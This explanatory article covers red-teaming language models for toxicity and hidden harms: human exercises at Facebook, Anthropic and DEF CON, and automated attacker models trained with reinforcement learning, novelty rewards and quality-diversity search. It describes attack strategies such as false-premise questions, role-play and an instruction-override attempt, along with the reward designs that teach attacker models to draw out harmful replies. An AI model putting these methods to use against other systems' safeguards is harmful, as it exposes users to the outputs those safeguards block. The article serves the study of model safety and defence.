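# Red-teaming language models for toxicity and hidden harms: methods, ethical limits and control of attack methods

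## What does it mean to red-team a language model?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find harmful behaviour that its developers can fix before users encounter it. The attackers are called the red team, and the model they attack is the target model. The red team may include employees of the developer, outside experts, hired crowdworkers, volunteers at a hacker convention or other language models. They mostly attack by sending the target adversarial prompts, which are inputs written or generated to draw out a harmful reply. An adversarial prompt can be a blunt request, an innocent-looking question or one turn in a long, friendly conversation.

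### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from the military, though accounts of the colour differ. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace it to the Cold War, when US forces had some of their own members play the enemy, the Soviet Union, in exercises. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, uses the term broadly for any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, whether by playing the adversary, arguing as devil's advocate or giving independent advice.

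The panel's examples of failure include the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the battle of Midway in 1942. The admiral in charge overruled the umpires when their rulings went against his own side. When someone asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, the answer was vague and nobody followed it up. At Midway, enemy carriers did appear on its flank, and the navy had gained nothing from finding this fatal weakness in the rehearsal.

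Computer security took up the method early. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described a US Air Force "tiger team" that had official permission to break into supposedly secure military computers. Its members signed on as ordinary users with limited access and tried to reach information they had no right to see. In every case Schell took part in, they found serious weaknesses within hours or days. One computer printed its password file when they simply asked for it by name. The best-designed system they met was Honeywell's Multics. Honeywell corrected all the implementation flaws the team had reported, but the team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

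Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, was an early public failure. Users set out to make it misbehave, and it sent racist and sexually charged messages to more than 50,000 followers before Microsoft took it down. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised two days after the launch. Lee said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but "had made a critical oversight for this specific attack". Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) opened *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* with that admission and set out to catch such oversights in advance. They had one model write test questions and a target model answer them, then used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to pick out the offensive replies.

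Schell's team knew its attack had worked once it had the password file, but a team that attacks a chatbot gets text, and somebody has to decide whether that text is harmful. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue that red-teaming works best where everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw, such as a leaked credit card number, and badly where the goal is as contested as "fairness". Nearly everyone would call a death threat toxic, but people disagree about many other sentences.

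### How a chatbot comes to refuse, and why it sometimes does not

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. Developers have to add this behaviour because the first stage of building a chatbot does not produce it.

In that first stage, pretraining, the model practises predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It can then reproduce whatever that text contains. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) examined the web pages used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found a significant amount of offensive and unreliable material, including news articles that people had shared on forums that have since been banned.

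One remedy is to filter toxic text out of the training data first, as Google and DeepMind have done with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 241 papers that used or studied the service, points out that it wrongly flags African-American English, writing by and about gay and transgender people, and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. A filter built on it removes a disproportionate share of these texts, which leaves the model worse at understanding the people who write them. The filter also tends to miss hateful text that avoids the usual vocabulary.

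The next stage is safety training, in which people or other models write or rate replies to difficult requests. Further training then makes the model more likely, but not certain, to produce the preferred kind of reply, including refusals. This works most reliably on requests that resemble the training examples, so odd phrasing, role-play or a different language can weaken the effect. Models are often less safe outside English, especially in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing.

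Many services then add filters, separate programs that check what the user sends, what the model replies, or both. The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of profanities and slurs. This only reduced the share of harmless openings for which GPT-2 wrote something toxic at least once in 25 tries from 48% to 43%, since an insult doesn't need a swearword. More training on non-toxic text worked better, reducing the share to 23%. Filters that use a trained classifier can catch more, but somebody has to choose the score at which they block. Perez and colleagues note that with a lower threshold, their own classifier misses fewer harmful texts but wrongly flags more harmless ones.

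A red team looks for inputs that get past all of these safeguards, from safety training to filters.

### Toxicity and hidden harm

Toxicity is hateful, insulting, threatening or sexually abusive text. A mild example is a chatbot calling a user stupid over a spelling mistake. A worse one is a chatbot advising a shopkeeper not to trust customers of a certain religion, which is toxic even if it is worded politely.

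Hidden harm is harmful behaviour that standard tests miss because it is rare, gradual, specific to a culture or confined to some languages. It need not be toxic. The chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested sometimes gave out real hospital telephone numbers as its own contact details, and it repeated private material from its training data. It also spoke more offensively about some groups than others, a bias that shows up only on average over many replies. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further ones more likely, which single-question tests could not have revealed. A tester in California may also see nothing wrong with a joke about a surname that an Indian reader would recognise as a caste insult.

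Toxicity, then, depends on the reader, and the same post can drive one person away and keep another scrolling. The history of Perspective API shows the problem with treating toxicity as a property that can be measured without regard to the reader. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment that conflicts with the last part of this definition. When researchers removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds, those people spent less time there.

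The scores also have problems. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 on its scale from 0 to 1, and the same insult in English 0.97. An early version rated as toxic a man's plain statement that he was gay. Researchers also disagree about what the scores mean. Gehman and colleagues read a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a sample in which half the texts were toxic, a mixture unlike any real body of text, so a score of 0.7 does not correspond to any frequency that could be measured.

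The judgements are not arbitrary. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that three of its researchers agreed with Perspective 88% of the time on 100 web documents and 80% of the time on 100 texts by GPT-2. The worst errors occur mostly where meaning depends on who is speaking to whom, as when someone quotes a slur to condemn it. A toxicity figure can be useful as long as readers know what person, classifier or language model judged the texts.

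### Fixed tests and red teams

In most safety testing, evaluators give every model the same list of prompts and compare the results, without using a red team. RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020, became one of the most influential lists for toxicity. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model received the first half and wrote 25 continuations, which Perspective scored.

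Toxic openings led to toxic continuations, as expected. More surprisingly, between 44% and 60% of harmless openings, depending on the model, led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. This is a strict measure, since a chance of just under 3% on each try is enough to give an opening even odds of at least one toxic continuation in 25. The five models, including GPT-3, were tested straight from pretraining, with no safety training, so the figures do not describe today's chatbots.

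A fixed set of prompts is useful for comparing models, because a difference in their scores should reflect a difference between the models. That holds only while the judge stays the same. Jigsaw, however, retrained Perspective from time to time without publishing version numbers. When other researchers ran the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts openings through a later version, about 10,000 of them moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the same rescoring also reordered a published ranking of 37 models. Nobody will be able to repeat such checks after the service closes on 31 December 2026, the date given in Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

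Even with a stable judge, a fixed set can only reveal failures that its questions happen to trigger. A red team adapts to the target model's responses. If the model refuses, the attackers rephrase, change the subject and come back, switch languages or spread the request over several turns, and when an attack partly works, they try more like it. One reason Perez and colleagues give for generating questions, and not just collecting them, is that attackers can try inputs that almost never occur in existing text.

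Red-teaming results are hard to compare. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts whose reply the judge calls harmful, depends on the attackers as well as the model, since a patient team can break a model that a hurried team could not. An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence of safety. It suggests low risk only for the kinds of input the team tried, which is why Friedler and colleagues warn against treating red-teaming as a seal of approval.

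In practice, the two kinds of test overlap. At DEF CON, a hacker convention, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models in August 2023. The organisers set 21 challenges in advance, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden card number or to claim that it was a licensed therapist. Some participants told Friedler and colleagues that this was not really red-teaming, since nobody could discover a kind of harm that was not already on the list. They had a point, but they still had to invent their own attacks, which people testing a model with RealToxicityPrompts do not do.

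### The cycle

Red-teaming a language model is a cycle of choosing which harms to look for, attacking the model, judging its replies, repairing it, testing it again, and deciding what to disclose.

The choice of which harms to test for shapes every later step of red-teaming, yet it tends to get the least scrutiny. Gillespie and colleagues observe that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful. They compare this with the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers' instincts and underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes current practice as covering a narrow set of risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory requirements or have already caused a public controversy. Hidden harms seldom meet any of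 these conditions.

After the judge has sorted the replies to the team's attacks, developers can remove offending examples from the training text, rewrite the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation, block certain phrases or do more safety training. The team then has to attack again. Majumdar and colleagues ask organisations to track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new one. Without this loop, they write, red-teaming is merely "performative". Honeywell's repaired Multics shows why the last check is needed. A repaired chatbot may start refusing harmless requests, so the second round needs ordinary questions as well as hostile ones.

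A red team must also decide whom to tell about its findings. By the end of an exercise, it has working attack prompts, transcripts, datasets and perhaps software that writes new attacks. Friedler and colleagues want findings disclosed so that other groups can learn from them and the public can judge the testing. The Defense Science Board, writing about military red teams, listed leaks to outsiders as a typical cause of failure, because a team that leaks loses the confidence of the people who have to act on its findings. Sharing attacks on language models poses a further difficulty because a working adversarial prompt is only text, and anyone who reads it can try it on another chatbot.

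## How do human red teams work, and what do they find?

Human red teams differ in who the testers are, what the organisers tell them and what they get paid for. Two early studies, from Facebook and Anthropic, give enough detail to follow an exercise from recruiting the testers to fixing the model.

### Facebook's bot-adversarial conversations

For *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each worker chatted with an English-language chatbot and tried to goad it into an unsafe reply. A conversation ran to 14 messages, counting both sides. The worker marked each of the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe and guessed how much of the population would object to it. Three other people then checked the labels. The 5,784 conversations became the Bot-Adversarial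 Dialogue dataset, which Perez and colleagues later used as a starting point for their automated attacks.

Xu and colleagues tried two versions of the briefing. The newer one told workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects and avoid obvious swearing. Workers who received it wrote fewer offensive messages. By their own labels, the odds of an unsafe reply roughly doubled, but according to the people who checked those labels, the odds rose by only about a fifth. Workers who are trying to get unsafe replies may be more inclined to believe they have succeeded. The odds of an unsafe reply also rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, and workers got better at eliciting such replies from one conversation to the next.

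The researchers then trained a classifier on the conversations and attached it to BlenderBot, Facebook's own chatbot. Whenever the classifier flagged the user's message or the planned reply, the chatbot suggested a harmless new topic instead. On 180 test conversations written by attackers, the share of safe replies rose from 55% to 94.4%, and people found the chatbot about as engaging as before. But the test conversations were fixed, so attackers had no chance to look for a way around the new classifier.

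### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

The following year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, reported a much larger exercise at Anthropic. They recruited 324 workers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. In a short briefing, the researchers asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave a few example topics. They also asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per attack and write down their plan before they began. The researchers warned workers about upsetting content, let them choose their own subjects and deliberately did not define "harmful".

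At each turn, the worker saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a bad reply, and it produced pairs of replies to the same message with the worse one labelled. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded, though other people who read the transcripts often disagreed about which ones.

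The researchers used the pairs to train a harmlessness model, a language model that predicts which of two replies the workers would find less harmful. It also scores single replies, with lower scores meaning more harm. The training pairs all came from attacks on one target model, which is why that model received 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks. The harmlessness model had no written definition of harm, so it could learn only from the workers' choices.

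Ganguli and colleagues compared four types of target model:

- The plain model had one sample conversation to imitate, just enough to make it answer like an assistant.
- The prompted model had 14 sample conversations, which showed an assistant being helpful, honest and harmless.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies each time. The harmlessness model scored them, and the worker saw only the two least harmful.
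- For the fourth type, the researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained the model itself to write replies that the harmlessness model scored highly, so it did not need to write 16 and discard most of them.

Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Workers did not know which model they were attacking.

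The researchers compared the models by the lowest harmlessness score in each conversation. By this measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three types showed no trend. Rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, though the largest RLHF model matched them on this score. The rejection-sampling models often resisted attacks by giving evasive answers, which makes a chatbot safer but less useful.

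The finding about size depends on the measure, since the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model, including RLHF. The researchers had also trained the RLHF models to raise the same score they later used to compare them, so the training itself accounts for some of the improvement. And because they paired each model with a harmlessness model of the same size, the trend could come from larger models learning better, larger harmlessness models providing a better training signal, or both. None of the models was perfectly safe by either measure.

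The researchers were surprised to find that the prompted model did no better than the plain one against human attackers. In their earlier work with fixed tests, the 14 sample conversations had made models noticeably less toxic, especially the largest. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the RealToxicityPrompts openings may be less adversarial than a person in conversation. If so, the fixed test overstated how well the sample conversations work as a safeguard.

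Reviewers labelled 1,000 transcripts from two of the 52-billion-parameter models by the subject of the attack. The most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and unethical but non-violent conduct such as lying or cheating. Attacks about lying and cheating succeeded more often than the others, perhaps because they were subtler. For example, a request for help wording a misleading reference for a former employee is harder to recognise than a request for a racist insult, because it looks much like ordinary office work. Many attacks fitted none of the prepared labels and were marked "Other". Across the whole dataset, the researchers also found 916 attempts to extract personal information. Some of the addresses the models gave in reply were invented.

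### What people are paid for

The workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so those who finished faster earned more per hour. Some saved time by reusing one sentence that asked for an insult, changing a word or two each time and submitting every version as a new attack. The researchers learned very little from these near-copies, although they made the dataset larger. Professionals who protect content moderators had advised paying workers for their time instead. The researchers were able to do this for the people who reviewed transcripts, who earned at least $20 an hour.

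About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues found that differences in the workers' skill could not explain their main results. This supports their comparison between models, but the data still lacks attacks that a different 50 people would have thought of. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey about themselves, 94 were white and one was Hispanic, and about two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. Xu and colleagues saw a related effect at Facebook, where the workers who completed the most tasks were also the more successful attackers. People who are good at this work seem to stay, and their habits come to dominate the data.

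*PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool for widening the range of attacks. Testers write a persona, and a language model then rewrites attacks from that persona's point of view. Eleven industry practitioners tried it. A persona may help a tester think of new questions, but it doesn't help the tester recognise an offensive answer.

Prizes reward successful attacks rather than the number of attempts, at least in principle. In a month-long contest that the company Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, participants competed for $171,800 and attacked 22 models. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts, or 3%, succeeded. As at DEF CON, the organisers set the 44 targets in advance, and contestants had no financial reason to pursue anything else.

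### Open and directed briefings

Anthropic's workers could choose any subject for their attacks, while Gray Swan's contestants worked from a list. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people, to see how much such differences matter. Briefings ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some did not define what counted as harmful, while others included systems of categories. Participants had between thirty minutes and two weeks.

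They then took five briefings written for human testers, including Facebook's and Anthropic's, and had a language model rewrite them to vary which harms they named and how precisely. The same model used each of the 45 resulting briefings to attack five target models. The kind of harm named in the briefing affected an attack's odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model did.

More precise briefings sometimes made attacks less successful. On one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the briefing mentioned physical harm in general, but 5.3% when it named a specific and severe example, which the model readily refused. For psychological harm, the most precise briefings did best across all five target models. Briefings with worked examples had a higher success rate than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), but there were only five original briefings, so something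 else about them could explain the gap. The attackers were themselves language models, and people may respond to instructions differently. Even so, the result fits what Xu and colleagues saw when they changed the briefing for their human workers. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing what the attackers were told to do.

### Experts

Crowdworkers are cheap to hire. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on them, or about $1.50 per attack, although engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold. But a worker who persuades a chatbot to describe how to build a weapon usually can't tell whether the instructions would work. Anthropic's workers also missed whole categories of attack. None of them tried to get the models to write malicious software, although the models had been trained on computer code. Anthropic's own staff, testing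 informally, found that the RLHF model would turn abusive if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the published dataset contained no attacks of that kind.

OpenAI has brought in outside specialists since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Staff first decide which areas most need testing, based on early results and the model's expected abilities, and then look for suitable people. For GPT-4, they prioritised fields such as natural science and cybersecurity. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, they focused more on misinformation and bias. Testers get open instructions when the aim is to discover new risks, and a fixed set of topics when it is to examine known ones. They record each prompt and reply, with a category, a risk level and the reasons for it, so that staff can turn the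 findings into automated tests.

The company also has to choose which version of the model the experts will test. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but that version is harder to use, and the findings may be out of date by the time of release. Testing the finished product shows what users encounter, but only after they have started using it.

Experts can find problems that nobody had thought to list. While testing the speech version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's red team noticed that the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which no set of written prompts could have revealed. Scientists also checked how well the o1 models could design biology experiments, a judgement that requires knowing when a protocol is wrong. Ahmad and colleagues add that outside testers make the results more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. However,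 they work for OpenAI and are describing its own programme. OpenAI also picks the experts, the version they test and the first list of topics, so an expert who would have asked about something else may never be invited.

Elsewhere, specialists seem to be rare. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with an expert from another field on red-teaming. One said that only a professional could judge whether a chatbot's instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Most were academics, fifteen of them doctoral students, so the interviews provide little evidence of what large companies do internally. *Organization Matters* (2025) covers industry in China, drawing on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming. They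 included in-house and outsourced testers, engineers and product managers, and more than half had been doing this work for less than a year.

### Public events

The DEF CON exercise of August 2023 brought in people a company would be unlikely to hire. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), Alan Mislove, an official in the White House science office, called it the first public assessment of its kind. Each participant had 50 minutes for the 21 challenges, and the winners received a graphics card. Participants held more than 17,000 conversations in total and submitted 2,702 results for judging.

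ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that judges accepted 76% of the submissions that showed faulty mathematics and 61% of those with false geographical claims. Attempts to make a chatbot excuse human rights violations such as forced child labour succeeded 20% of the time, and attempts to make it call one group of people less valuable than another succeeded 24% of the time. These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's 35% because they cover only what people chose to submit, presumably their better efforts.

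The most reliable method was to ask a question that contained a false assumption, which the chatbot often accepted and built on. One participant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the largest producer of iron. Qatar isn't the largest producer, but the chatbot wrote about the country's rich reserves of ore. Telling a chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Accounts differ on whether role-play worked. ITPro Today reports that the chatbots mostly resisted it, while the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists it among the successful strategies.

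The organisers concluded from the false assumptions that the opinions and circumstances people mention in normal conversation can steer a chatbot's replies in the same way as a deliberate attack. Users who aren't trying to break anything may get the answer they hoped for instead of a correct one. A team of specialists looking for elaborate tricks could easily overlook this.

The event was less useful for showing which models had which faults. The published conversations did not name the model's developer, and some of the eight models were research versions with little safety training, while others had additional filters. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) conducted 26 interviews and visited three public events. They object more broadly that such events let people comment on finished systems but give them no say in what gets built. They think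 the events are valuable mainly for teaching the public how these models fail.

The organisers changed the rules for the 2024 event because a single bad reply can show where to look but isn't a proper evaluation, as they explained in AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. Participants had to write reports on flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and convince a panel from its safety programme that the model's public documentation needed changing. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. That is far fewer findings than the year before, but each had to describe a fault in the model rather than a single bad reply. Neither event did much to correct the bias towards American testers and English. Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, has organised multilingual exercises for the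 Asia-Pacific region to address this.

### What becomes of the transcripts

Developers can use a red team's transcripts to train a classifier, as Facebook did, or a harmlessness model, as Anthropic did. If they publish the transcripts, other researchers can use them too. Ten of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed used existing datasets instead of making their own. Some had little choice, because few datasets existed when they began. Others wanted their results to be comparable with those of earlier papers.

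Reusing datasets saves money, but it also passes on earlier decisions about what counts as harm. One researcher selected mostly requests for illegal acts from an older dataset, considering false news about celebrities less serious. Another found that a collection with over a hundred entries for harmful actions mostly repeated the same action in different words. Someone who built a new dataset about social stigma kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. The interviewees who reused data rarely questioned its definitions, though one removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels.

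Attacks that unfold over a conversation have largely disappeared as well. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single-prompt attacks, although Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that chatbots become easier to provoke as a conversation goes on. The older data is still used. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), which describes a competition in judging chatbots, lists the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations among its sources. The people who labelled those conversations all lived in the United States, and the chatbots they were provoking are now more than five years old.

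## How do language models red-team other language models?

An attacker model is a language model that writes adversarial prompts. It can produce hundreds of thousands of them, but it tends to repeat whatever has worked before, like the crowdworkers who resubmitted one sentence with a word changed. Much of the research since 2022 has tried to reduce this repetition.

### The loop and four ways to run it

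Later systems have mostly kept the loop that Perez and colleagues built from an attacker model, a target model and a classifier. The classifier scores each of the target's answers by its estimated probability of being offensive, so people need to read only the answers with high scores.

The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. It had no safety training, only a prompt that set the tone of a polite assistant. Gopher also served as the attacker, with a different prompt. The researchers trained a much smaller version of Gopher as the classifier, using Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations. They had found Perspective API inaccurate for this purpose because it scored each reply without the preceding conversation.

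The simplest way to generate questions with the attacker is zero-shot generation, which uses neither examples nor training. The researchers gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask somebody and had it write the first item. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. Few of the questions were themselves offensive, but 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

Stochastic few-shot generation builds on those results. The attacker's prompt for each new question includes five earlier questions as examples, picked at random but with a strong preference for those that drew offensive replies. The chance of picking a question is proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the score of its reply and T is the temperature, set to 0.1. At that setting, a question whose reply scored 0.9 is about 2,981 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1. At a temperature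 of 1, it would be only 2.2 times as likely. This method drew offensive replies more often than zero-shot generation, and the questions stayed about as varied.

In supervised learning, the researchers trained the attacker itself on 90% of the successful zero-shot questions, which made it more likely to write similar ones, and kept the other 10% to check the training. They went through the questions only once so that the attacker would not memorise them. It drew about as many offensive replies as the few-shot method, with less variety.

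Reinforcement learning started from this trained attacker. The attacker writes a question, receives a reward based on the reply, and adjusts to make highly rewarded questions more likely. The reward is −log(1 − r), where r is the reply's score. It is 0.7 for a score of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. Raising a score from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9, so the attacker keeps gaining by improving questions that already work. Text without a question mark received a reward of −3.

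On its own, this reward would drive the attacker towards a single question. The researchers therefore added a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the attacker's choice of words drifts from that of the model it started as. Training minimises

α × (drift penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss),

where the loss falls as the reward rises. The researchers tried values of α between 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.3, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The attacker had discovered that Gopher answered badly when someone asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and it kept asking.

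### Why success costs variety

The reward is an average over all the questions the attacker writes, so the attacker can raise it most by repeating the best question it has found. It gets no extra reward for finding a second one. The drift penalty only slows this. In an idealised version of the training, each question's original probability ends up multiplied by exp(R(1 − α)/α), where R is the question's reward. This favours a question scored 0.99 over an equally natural one scored 0.9 by about 215 to 1 when α is 0.3, and by about 32 to 1 when α is 0.4. In the experiment, the attacker with α at 0.4 wrote questions about as varied and effective as those of Facebook's paid human attackers.

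Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the experiment with much smaller models, using GPT-2 to attack Facebook's BlenderBot. Zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time. The most successful reinforcement-learning attacker drew them 68.91% of the time, but 83% of its questions contained the same sexual word. Reinforcement learning had mostly amplified what the earlier steps happened to find, since that word was already common in the few-shot questions used to prepare the attacker. A second attacker, prepared on zero-shot questions, produced more varied questions but drew offensive replies only 4.15% of the time.

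The zero-shot questions succeeded less often but were more useful for repairs, because 10,000 questions about invisibility show a developer only one fault. Perez and colleagues sorted the 18,444 zero-shot questions that worked into 100 groups by wording. They found that the chatbot went along with questions that assumed bad behaviour and became vulgar when asked about embarrassing moments. They also traced one offensive joke to the training text, where it appeared 546 times. The same loop exposed the chatbot's hidden harms when they used different opening text and checks.

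### Rewarding novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, changed what the attacker earns. Their attacker maximises

R(y) − β·KL − λ·log π(x) + novelty(x).

R(y) is the toxicity score of the reply y, and KL is the usual drift penalty. The third term is a bonus for randomness, which is larger when π(x), the probability the attacker gives to its question x, is lower. The novelty term falls as the question becomes more similar to those the attacker has already asked. One part of it counts shared runs of words. Another compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, so a paraphrase of an earlier question adds little to the reward.

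Randomness alone did not help much, because an attacker can vary its wording at random and still keep asking the same few questions. The novelty term works better because it depends on a record of past questions. The researchers also tried rewarding questions that drew varied replies, but the attacker could earn that reward by repeating questions. Against two chatbots without much safety training, the novelty-seeking attacker found more questions that worked, and more varied ones, than plain reinforcement learning did. An attacker that keeps exploring seems less likely to settle for the first weak spot it finds.

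The researchers then attacked LLaMA2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model from Meta that had given no toxic replies on a fixed test. Their attacker, the smallest version of GPT-2, found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier counted as toxic. The published examples are less alarming than the number. In one, the chatbot wrote that college football was not a real activity, and the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 51%. In another, it wrote that a language model could not become a doctor, and the classifier put the probability at 94%. These replies are confused, but few readers would call them toxic. An attacker that explores widely also finds replies that the classifier wrongly labels toxic.

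*DiveR-CT* (2024) treats harmfulness as a condition to satisfy instead of seeking the most toxic reply possible, which leaves the attacker model freer to pursue novelty.

### Filling a grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used quality-diversity search, a method from evolutionary computing that looks for many good solutions of different kinds, instead of training the attacker. The search covered a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack and looked for the best prompt for each of the 100 cells.

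In each round, the program takes a prompt from one cell and chooses another cell to improve, usually one whose current prompt works badly. The attacker model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's harm and then its style. If the result is too close to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target model answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the target's answer to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt led to the more harmful answer. This way, an attack about fraud can become the starting point for one about hacking. The search did worse when the researchers turned off this borrowing between cells.

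The judge compared answers instead of scoring them, partly because a score has a maximum. Once a prompt reaches that maximum, the score can no longer guide the search to a better one.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against small safety-trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The filter for near-copies discarded about a quarter of the rewritten prompts. Without the filter, 99% of prompts worked, but the overlap in wording between them rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trade-off between success and variety remains, but it is far milder than in reinforcement learning, where the most successful attackers repeated one word in most of their questions.

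The researchers also trained the Llama 2 model to refuse 1,200 of these prompts. The attack success rate for other prompts from the same searches fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they reran the whole search on the retrained model, the rate reached 39%. Testing only with prompts from the original searches would therefore have overstated the improvement.

The grid includes only the ten kinds of harm that people chose, so it leaves out any kind they did not think of.

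### Generating the goals as well

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to automate that choice too. Their method, developed at OpenAI, produces a long list of goals and then trains an attacker to achieve them. A language model can generate the goals or extract them from existing data. For the experiments on unsafe replies, the researchers gave the model thousands of requests that human testers had written for Anthropic. For each request, it produced a description of the tester's goal and a specific yes-or-no question for judging whether a reply met that goal.

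The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal in a row. Its reward is a product:

success × closeness to the example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

Because the terms are multiplied, the attacker cannot make up for failing at one by excelling at another. Half of the success term comes from the yes-or-no question and half from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The closeness term applies only to the first attempt and keeps it near an example for that goal. Since the examples are varied, the attacks should be too. The difference term applies to later attempts. In one version, the researchers first removed the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so that only a change of style or tactic counted as different. They added the brevity term because the attacker had learned to look original by padding its prompts with arbitrary text.

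They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, using attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 that had no safety training and so would not refuse to generate attacks. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal. Variety measures how much the attacks differ in meaning, and higher is better.

| How the attacker works | Attack success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| No training, one example to imitate | 1% | 0.24 |
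| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for success | 96% | 0.02 |
| With the novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 |
| With generated goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 |
| With generated goals, rewarded for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 |
| The same, with only style counted as difference | 79% | 0.14 |

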